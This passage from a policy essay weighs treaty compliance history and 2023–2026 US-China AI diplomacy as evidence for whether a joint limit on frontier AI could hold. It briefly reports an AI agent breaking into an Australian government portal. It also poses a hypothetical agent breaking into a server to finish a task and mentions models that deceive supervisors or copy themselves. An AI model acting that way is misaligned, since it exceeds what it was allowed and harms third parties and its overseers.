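Private firms can also break a treaty without their government's approval. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, required China to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that global emissions had risen after 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, when they should have been falling steadily. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China, using measurements from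 stations in South Korea and Japan and computer models of the winds that had carried the gas there. Eastern China's emissions in 2014 to 2017 were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2008 to 2012, give or take 3,000. This regional increase explained 40 to 60 percent of the global one, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest of the global increase.

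Chinese officials at first said they had found only small amounts of illegal production, but they inspected factories and closed some. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. No country left the protocol or punished China. Enforcement was easier than it usually is in arms control, because the violators were foam makers saving money and Beijing gained nothing important from protecting them.

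Outsiders took about five years from the first violation to expose the CFC-11 emissions, about as long to confront Russia over its missile, and 17 years to get firm evidence of the Soviet germ programme. These delays are all far longer than the year or less that a cheat would need in Gan's model. But none of these treaties had international inspectors at the relevant sites during the cheating. The delays therefore indicate how slow detection from outside can be, and are a poor guide to how quickly resident inspectors would notice a violation at an AI data centre.

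### Japan accepts second place, then leaves

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known case of a rising power that accepted a lower limit. It allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships, 60 percent of the 525,000 tons that the United States and Britain were each allowed. The Japanese navy had wanted 70 percent. American code-breakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so the US negotiators knew that Japan would settle for less if they held out. Japan also got a promise that the powers would not build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The navy was taking nearly a third of Japan's national budget, and the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, thought that Japan would lose a building race against a much richer country.

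*AI Dialogue with China*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, treats the naval treaty's failure as a warning. The treaty seemed to work for about a decade. Then Japan withdrew in 1934, leaving the other members with navies organised around limits that their rival no longer recognised. In R Street's view, the treaty had only shifted the competition in favour of the country willing to leave.

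That account omits that Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, which gave its rivals time to react. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, and Japan laid down the giant battleship *Yamato* only in November 1937. The United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed it, because Congress had not paid for them, but in 1934 Congress authorised construction up to the limits. Within a few years American shipyards were outbuilding Japan's by a wide margin. It is hard to see what permanent advantage Japan gained. The treaty did, however, push all the navies to compete in building cruisers, because it had not limited their number.

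Japan's reasons for changing its mind are more worrying for an AI deal. Many naval officers had resented the lower ratio from the start. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in November 1930, after his government accepted further limits in London. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and the military gained power over civilian leaders. By 1934 Japan was demanding equality, which the United States and Britain refused. A Chinese government that accepted second place in AI might face similar anger at home, and the deal might not outlast the leaders who signed it.

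### Four American exits

American presidents have also ended agreements that other governments were keeping, or mostly keeping.

| Agreement | US exit | Washington's main reason | Had the other side broken it? | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | June 2002 | To build defences against countries such as North Korea | Washington alleged no current violation | Russia dropped another treaty, START II, the next day |
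| Iran nuclear deal | May 2018 | Limits would expire and did not cover missiles | International inspectors reported compliance | Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
| INF Treaty | August 2019 | Russia's missile; China was not bound | Yes | Neither side has limits on such missiles |
| Open Skies | November 2020 | Russian restrictions on flights | Partly, according to Washington | Russia left in December 2021 |

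The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. Like the ABM and INF treaties, it let members leave on six months' notice. The Iran deal was a political agreement that the Senate never approved, so a new president could abandon it by restoring sanctions.

China had a direct stake in two of these exits. It had helped negotiate the Iran deal, and in 2019 the United States sanctioned units of a Chinese state shipping company for carrying Iranian oil. American officials complained that the INF Treaty constrained them in Asia while China, which had never joined, built hundreds of missiles of the kind the treaty banned. The treaty would have prohibited the launcher that the US Army took to the Philippines in 2024.

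The Iran case is probably the most discouraging for Beijing. Iran accepted intrusive inspections and passed them, but lost most of the benefits under the next US president. Senate ratification would give an AI deal more legal standing but would not make it permanent. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved. Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating, because six months' notice lets the other country restart its own work on the same day as the country that leaves. That protection would be most useful to a country with enough chips to keep up once the limits ended, and China may not have enough.

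### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, according to Africanews' *us russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but Russia had already suspended its participation in early 2023, demanding an end to American support for Ukraine, and stopped sharing data about its forces. The United States then withheld its own data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

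In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's main limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but Washington never formally answered, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026) reported that when the treaty expired, Trump said he wanted a new one and complained that the old one was badly negotiated and "grossly violated".

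Russia says it will stay within New START's limits as long as the United States does. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, suggested in February that the United States might exceed them. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both countries began putting more warheads on their missiles.

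Negotiators agreed that same week to start new talks quickly. Nearly eight months later the talks had not begun, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

The United States and Russia have not yet visibly rushed to build more weapons since the treaty ended. Lewis (2026), an arms control specialist, writes in *The 700 Club* that both are still below 700 missiles and bombers, though the last figures they exchanged, 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia, date from September 2022. Lewis puts China's total at about 492, or 642 if it loaded every launcher, and proposes that all three presidents pledge to stay at or below 700. No country would have to dismantle anything, and the pledge would need no inspectors because satellites can count missiles and bombers. It would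 not stop China from adding warheads, and Lewis presents it mainly as a way to gain time for talks. An AI ceiling set somewhat above what the United States or China can do now would also require neither country to give anything up, but satellites could not check it as easily.

### China's record

China called the 1963 test ban treaty a fraud and did not sign it, so it was not bound by the ban. It exploded its first atomic bomb the next year and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980, longer than any other country.

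China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. In the early 1980s it reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design, and two decades later documents with Chinese text turned up in Libya after passing through a Pakistani smuggling network. China's record since joining is better but imperfect. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for uranium enrichment machines at a laboratory closed to international inspectors. After the United States objected, China promised in May 1996 to stop helping facilities closed to inspectors.

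China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after its last announced test. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it has never taken effect. American officials now allege that China has resumed testing. The two governments have quietly discussed the charge in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). If the allegation is true, China has gone back on the most demanding nuclear restraint it has accepted.

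China has been a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. It declared former production sites and admits international inspectors to its chemical plants, though American reports have questioned whether it declared all of its past programme. Lewis thinks verifying a three-way deal on warheads would require giving inspectors far more access than China has ever allowed.

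China has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads and is producing more, while the United States and Russia have several times as many. Beijing argues that the two larger powers should cut first, and repeated this in February 2026. It held nuclear talks with Washington in November 2023 but dropped them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. AI talks could also end over a dispute unrelated to AI.

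China's position may have softened slightly. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the others make deep cuts first. But Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable and no mention of negotiations on arms reductions. Trump said that day that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. The last official American count was 3,748, so the United States would still have nearly three times as many as China. If Trump described the offer accurately, China would accept a freeze that left it with a much smaller arsenal.

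McGuire calls China's record of keeping its arms control commitments "poor" but does not list violations. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, so its leaders lack the sense of shared responsibility that the crisis gave Americans and Russians. But in 1969, after border fighting, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites, and senior Chinese leaders left Beijing in fear of a strike. The experience pushed China away from Moscow and towards the United States, but it did not lead to an arms agreement.

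Some scholars read the same record more favourably. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros, a China specialist who later worked in the Obama White House, traced how China moved from rejecting nonproliferation rules to accepting most of them, largely under steady American pressure. Its promises on missile exports stayed weaker than those on nuclear exports. In *Social States* (2008), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined why China signed the 1996 test ban, which favoured the United States because it had data from more than 1,000 tests to China's 45. Johnston concluded that Beijing signed largely to avoid being seen as blocking a popular treaty. The Chinese government's own account, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), calls the country's role in arms control "constructive".

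McGuire's claim that China refuses limits is the best supported, because the refusals are documented. The claim that China breaks its promises relies more on exports to Pakistan and on disputed intelligence about testing. China has signed few limits and so has had few chances to break them, which means nobody can say with much confidence how it would behave under a strict one. It did once accept a limit that preserved an American advantage, the test ban, but it did so along with most of the world and not in a bargain with the United States alone.

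### Talking without signing

R Street concludes from the naval treaty and the germ weapons ban that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing binding. It argues that both treaties failed because compliance was hard to check and countries could break them with little consequence, and that both problems would be worse with AI. AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its abilities. Research that obeys a treaty looks the same as research that breaks it. A country that limited its own companies would give others a chance to catch up. R Street would therefore confine talks to shared concerns, crisis channels and voluntary norms. It offers the Cold War hotline as a model because it was useful without limiting anyone.

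The germ weapons case is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed, so the treaty did not require it to end a programme. Refusing to sign would not have stopped the Soviet programme. Talking and signing also sometimes happen together. Washington and Moscow agreed on the test ban less than seven weeks after agreeing to set up the hotline.

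People who favour an AI treaty usually reply that these failures show the need for verification. The INF Treaty supports them. While inspections continued, Moscow destroyed its banned missiles and nobody caught it building new ones. It tested a missile that violated the treaty only after inspections had ended. Negotiators of an AI treaty could count chips instead of model parameters, which would give them a measure closer to the warship tonnage used in naval treaties.

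Chemical weapons inspectors can confirm that a government has destroyed what it declared much more easily than they can find what it hid. International inspectors watched Russia destroy nearly 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, a task it finished in 2017. The following year Russian operatives used Novichok, an undeclared nerve agent, in the English city of Salisbury. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Hidden stocks matter less when they are too small to change the balance of power, but nobody yet knows how small a hidden AI project would have to be to be harmless.

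### What compliance statistics leave out

Famous betrayals are a biased sample, since treaties that work get little attention. In an influential 1993 article, *On Compliance*, the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that governments keep most of their agreements most of the time. Withdrawals are also uncommon. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, a small number given that many of them had dozens of members.

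George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered the Chayeses in 1996 that high compliance may only mean that governments sign treaties that require little. Suppose governments consider ten agreements, six that require only what everyone planned to do anyway and four that require a real sacrifice. They sign and keep all six easy ones, but sign only two of the hard ones and break one of those. They have kept seven of the eight agreements they signed, or 88 percent, but only half of the hard ones. The rate for hard agreements is more relevant to a joint limit on frontier AI, which would also require a real sacrifice.

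Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this selection bias by using governments' wider treaty-joining behaviour to estimate how willing each was to commit itself. They still found that membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) pooled 224 studies of many kinds of treaty and found that, outside trade and finance, most treaties had failed to achieve their aims. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed to help. The two findings are compatible, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unlike many treaties, has inspectors and the threat of sanctions behind it.

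Undetected cheating biases the figures in the other direction. A researcher compiling such data in 1985 could have listed the Soviet Union as no more than a suspected violator of the Biological Weapons Convention.

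## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far

Neither the United States nor China has yet promised anything that would slow its own AI down, so they have no record of keeping or breaking AI agreements with each other. Since November 2023 they have held a few meetings and issued some short statements, first under Joe Biden and then, after a gap of 18 months, under Donald Trump.

### Talks under Biden

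Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. Two weeks earlier, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by 28 countries and the European Union that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. Neither agreement required the two governments to do more than meet.

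The two governments held only one round of AI talks while Biden was in office, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint text. McGuire recalls a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, describe the same mismatch and say that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Both accounts are American.

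The two presidents' last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, produced more. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This committed the United States to little new, because it had already made the same pledge alongside Britain and France and had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, because each thought the rule wise for its own reasons and diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. If so, the statement was closer to a pair of parallel measures than to a joint limit. Neither side can check whether the other is complying, since nobody outside a country's chain of command can see how far a launch decision relies on software.

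### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. The company shared Mythos with selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access. None were Chinese, and Amodei had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

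Trump met Xi in Beijing five weeks after the announcement. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

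Open-weight models make terrorism a harder first subject than it looks. Neither government has to hold back its own AI to oppose terrorism, but criminals and terrorists can use open-weight models too, and many of the best are Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure on open models as a hidden attempt to make its companies less competitive. Washington would also find such pressure awkward, since its AI policy encourages American companies to publish open models.

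### Two texts from one summit

The new dialogue began in September as part of trade negotiations. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry says the first session took place in the United States during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts.

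| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

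The two passages contain the same commitments, and neither mentions a limit on AI. The most revealing difference is what they call the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese passage calls it AI. The word itself matters little, but the mismatch is a reason to compare American accounts of what Beijing has accepted with Chinese ones.

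Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi spoke of jointly guarding against the misuse of AI. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but the Chinese statement gave few details.

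### What the incident channel would carry

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. An AI incident is harder to recognise than a nuclear crisis, which limits the comparison some commentators have made with the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

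In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts by itself on a computer, broke into an Australian government portal. Information Age reported that the Australian government learned of it only in September. A government can't pass on a warning that its own companies haven't given it, so a working channel between Washington and Beijing would also need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents. The two governments would have to decide whether the channel should cover a break-in like this one, which had little direct effect and whose victim was a third country.

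The most detailed Chinese proposals appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. People involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been too short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The article calls for common grades of AI risk, so that both governments mean the same thing by a "major risk" or a serious loss of control. It also proposes that they agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and how to deal with a government that fails to report.

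The last item would make communicating through the channel a binding duty. That duty would be hard to enforce, because a government can object to a missing report only if it learns of the incident some other way. Honest reports would also be risky, since describing how a model escaped may reveal what it can do, which is a small version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

### Shenzhen and the November round

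On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

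The day after that meeting, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two descriptions from him that do not quite match. He first described an agreement that people should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Taken literally, the first version would cover even AI that picks targets within seconds, as a missile defence system might have to. The second would require almost no change today, because no government is known to let software start a major operation. Both go beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

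Chinese accounts of the meeting are more general. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), the state news agency's report in Russian, says Xi urged the two countries to coordinate, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described, but Xi was urging action, not reporting a deal. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account records Trump calling for cooperation on super intelligence, but describes no specific safety mechanism. The only evidence for the military understanding is therefore one American official's statement. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in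 charge of military AI* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the dialogue round promised for November took place. 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* recorded that on 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when it would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department responsible. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still carried a note that the next round was due that month. No report of a meeting, list of delegates or result seems to have appeared by early December. The officials may have met quietly, counted their talks in Shenzhen as the November round, or missed the date.

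Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda is trade, specifically tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a tariff truce. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for the meeting. AI could still come up, because the AI dialogue began inside the trade consultations and Bessent represents Washington in both. For the same reason, a dispute over tariffs could delay the AI talks.

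The table sets out what each step requires.

| Step | Promise | Binding? | Can the other side check? | Cost to either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Hold talks on AI | No | Yes, by turning up | Almost none |
| Geneva, May 2024 | None | No | Nothing to check | Almost none |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on nuclear use | No | No | Little, since it matched US policy |
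| Beijing, May 2026 | Start a new dialogue | No | Yes, by turning up | Almost none |
| Washington, September 2026 | Exchange views on AI | No | Yes, by turning up | Officials' time, and perhaps some secrets |
| Washington, September 2026 | Set up an incident channel | No duty to report in the published passages | Only if incidents come to light elsewhere | Embarrassment and lost secrets, if used honestly |
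| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, by the US account | No | No | Little if only major operations count, more if all decisions do |

### A technical exchange or a first step to limits

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both governments to meet often to compare how they test and control models. The first agenda would be limited to hacking, errors that could wreck critical infrastructure, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models. They do not want the dialogue to become a negotiation. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, under which neither government would adopt a safeguard in exchange for a concession.

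Parallel measures avoid the fear of being cheated. A country that stops its models from helping terrorists build a weapon protects its own people whatever its rival does, so it needs no inspectors and has no reason to wait. Parallel measures work much less well for a pause, because a country that paused alone would still fear losing to its rival.

Technical exchanges could still change what governments believe. If testers from one country showed the other's officials a model that deceived its supervisors, those officials might worry more about losing control of AI and see more value in joint restraint. Any later cap on AI would also need common tests and definitions, which technical experts could work out without mentioning a cap.

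Several people want the talks to aim at limits from the start. McGuire, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities", though he thinks the United States must widen its lead first. IFP would use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for pacing. Amodei has argued that strict regulation of frontier AI would require the United States and China to cooperate. Abiri suggests the smaller step of discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose such rules at home without a deal, but they would become a joint limit only if both governments agreed to make matching rules binding.

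Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposed a crisis-management mechanism with red lines for risks including AI-enabled hacking, autonomous military escalation and the theft of models. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought the next phase of talks could not achieve this much. By late November the two governments had announced an incident channel and, if Bessent is right, agreed on a rule about autonomous military action. They had moved towards Triolo's list faster than MacCarthy and Schonander expected, but they had not agreed on definitions, without which the red lines would mean little.

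MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until a gradual process had restored some trust, and they advise the two governments not to aim at a treaty "or even shared norms". Their caution makes sense, given that the two delegations could not keep to one subject in Geneva. But they do not say how long the process should take, and if AI is close to automating AI research, a few years of confidence-building could use up the time in which a limit would help.

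The Atlantic Council, also a Washington think tank, took a middle position before the September summit in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose headline continues, "Don't count them out either." The first half of the headline has held up better so far, because the two presidents have since met twice without promising to slow AI.

Britain wants to bring in other countries. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office, and plans to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China may accept the principle more readily than the G20 setting, since Guo Jiakun says in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)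 that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Trump is the larger obstacle, because he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes global regulation that could control or stifle the technology.

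## Whether both governments fear losing control of AI

Most people who hope for a deal assume that both Washington and Beijing fear losing control of AI, because a government without that fear has little reason to slow down. Officials in both capitals have talked about the danger, but such statements are weak evidence of fear because they are easy to make. Rules on their own companies are stronger evidence, because complying costs those companies money. The strongest evidence would be a government accepting a weaker position in the AI race because of the danger, and neither has clearly done so.

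### What Chinese leaders and scientists say

In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping announced the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). In the next sentence he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Beijing often uses about American export controls.

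WAICO has so far set no limits on AI. Xi presented it as a way to meet the needs of developing countries, and announced 5,000 training places, regional centres for using AI and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, calls WAICO Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's programme for AI supply chains. Some experts, however, heard a hint in Xi's speech that Beijing might restrict Chinese open-weight models if they caused security problems.

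Other Chinese officials have said similar things for years. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, and it chose the most encouraging quotations it could find. At Davos in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can drive fast with confidence unless the brakes work. He promised that China "will not engage in reckless international competition", the newsletter AI Safety in China reported.

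China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out different priorities in a September 2026 article. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) summarises the six major risks he listed. The first was to "political security", because hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply. The others included cyberattacks, espionage, American technology controls and military uses of AI. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. He mostly feared what other people would do with AI, and in Martin's account none of the six risks is an AI system escaping from the people who run it.

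Some prominent Chinese scientists fear AI itself. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, warned in 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told an American senator's panel in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Neither is an outsider, since both help to lead China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025.

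Yao has also signed joint warnings with Western scientists through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, he, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their other red lines would bar AI systems from seeking undue power, helping build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks or deceiving their makers. Participants at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 called for red lines that countries could verify. A ban on unapproved self-improvement would limit automated AI research, but the scientists could not commit their governments to it.

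Sceptics wonder whether such warnings are a performance for foreigners. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers it unlikely that the statements are mainly aimed at audiences abroad. But it finds it plausible that some experts, especially those who came to the subject late and have said little of substance, speak up mainly to join a global class of farsighted thinkers.

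It is harder to judge how far policymakers share the scientists' fear. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) concludes that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, describes two small exercises in which influential members of China's AI policy community ranked seven risks over the coming decade. Employment rose from sixth place in early 2024 to second in early 2026. So worry about AI is growing in Beijing, but some of the new worry is about unemployment, which a pause in frontier research would address only indirectly.

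### Several meanings of "loss of control"

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out that Chinese sources use "loss of control" in many different senses, as the Center for American Progress notes. In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, the military lawyer Li Qiang likewise found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and collected several uses of the term. The table gives an example of each use and the kind of measure that would address it.

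| What people lose control of | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system as a whole | A model gathers resources, copies itself and resists attempts to stop it | Limits on frontier development |
| An agent's behaviour | An agent with a badly specified goal does physical damage | Testing, monitoring and an off switch |
| Dangerous knowledge | A terrorist learns from a model how to make a chemical weapon | Filtering of training data and answers, and limits on release |

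Only the first is the kind of loss of control that motivates most proposals for a joint regime. The third is misuse by people, which American officials discuss as a problem of non-state actors. The two governments could therefore sign a statement against "loss of control" and mean only that chatbots should not give terrorists instructions for making weapons.

Whether an incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. Li suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and helps to organise or plan its operations, and "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the act in question. Suppose a company sets an AI agent a legitimate task and the agent breaks into a server to complete it. The company might have overall control, since it organised the work,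 but it would not have effective control, because nobody ordered the break-in. If Washington and Beijing set up a channel for reporting incidents, they would need to agree on which test applies before either could say that the other had failed to report one.

### The rules China has made

Chinese regulators have warned in national guidance since September 2024 that AI could escape human control. In the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, they said they could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The second version, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an expert commentary on the regulator's website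 said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

The third version of the framework came out the day after the state security minister's article. It covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the framework also warns of a "self-accelerating" trend in AI. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. He seems to be right about how they describe the danger, but the framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

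China's binding rules on AI mostly address issues other than loss of control. Developers must put public AI services through a government security review and register them before launch, which is stricter than anything the United States required before 2026. These reviews deal heavily with what a model says. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that standards issued in the name of AI safety that year matched the Communist Party's existing system of information control. A model that avoids forbidden political topics could pass such a review and still be hard to stop once it acts by itself.

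That emphasis began to shift in 2026. In May the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks and call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In August a Foreign Ministry official said China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. A binding rule on agents would be stronger evidence of concern about losing control than another edition of the framework.

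Despite these warnings, China has not decided to slow AI development. Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official documents, summarises the state security ministry's warnings and observes that China still plans to advance on all AI fronts. Its "AI Plus" programme aims to spread the technology through industry, government and daily life. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop with both speed and stability.

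### Washington's restrictions and what they were for

The American record is almost the reverse. President Trump has publicly dismissed the danger, calling fears of human extinction a "hoax" in September 2026, but his administration has restricted American models more tightly than its rhetoric suggests. The Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that when asked whether the industry should slow down, Trump answered that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way.

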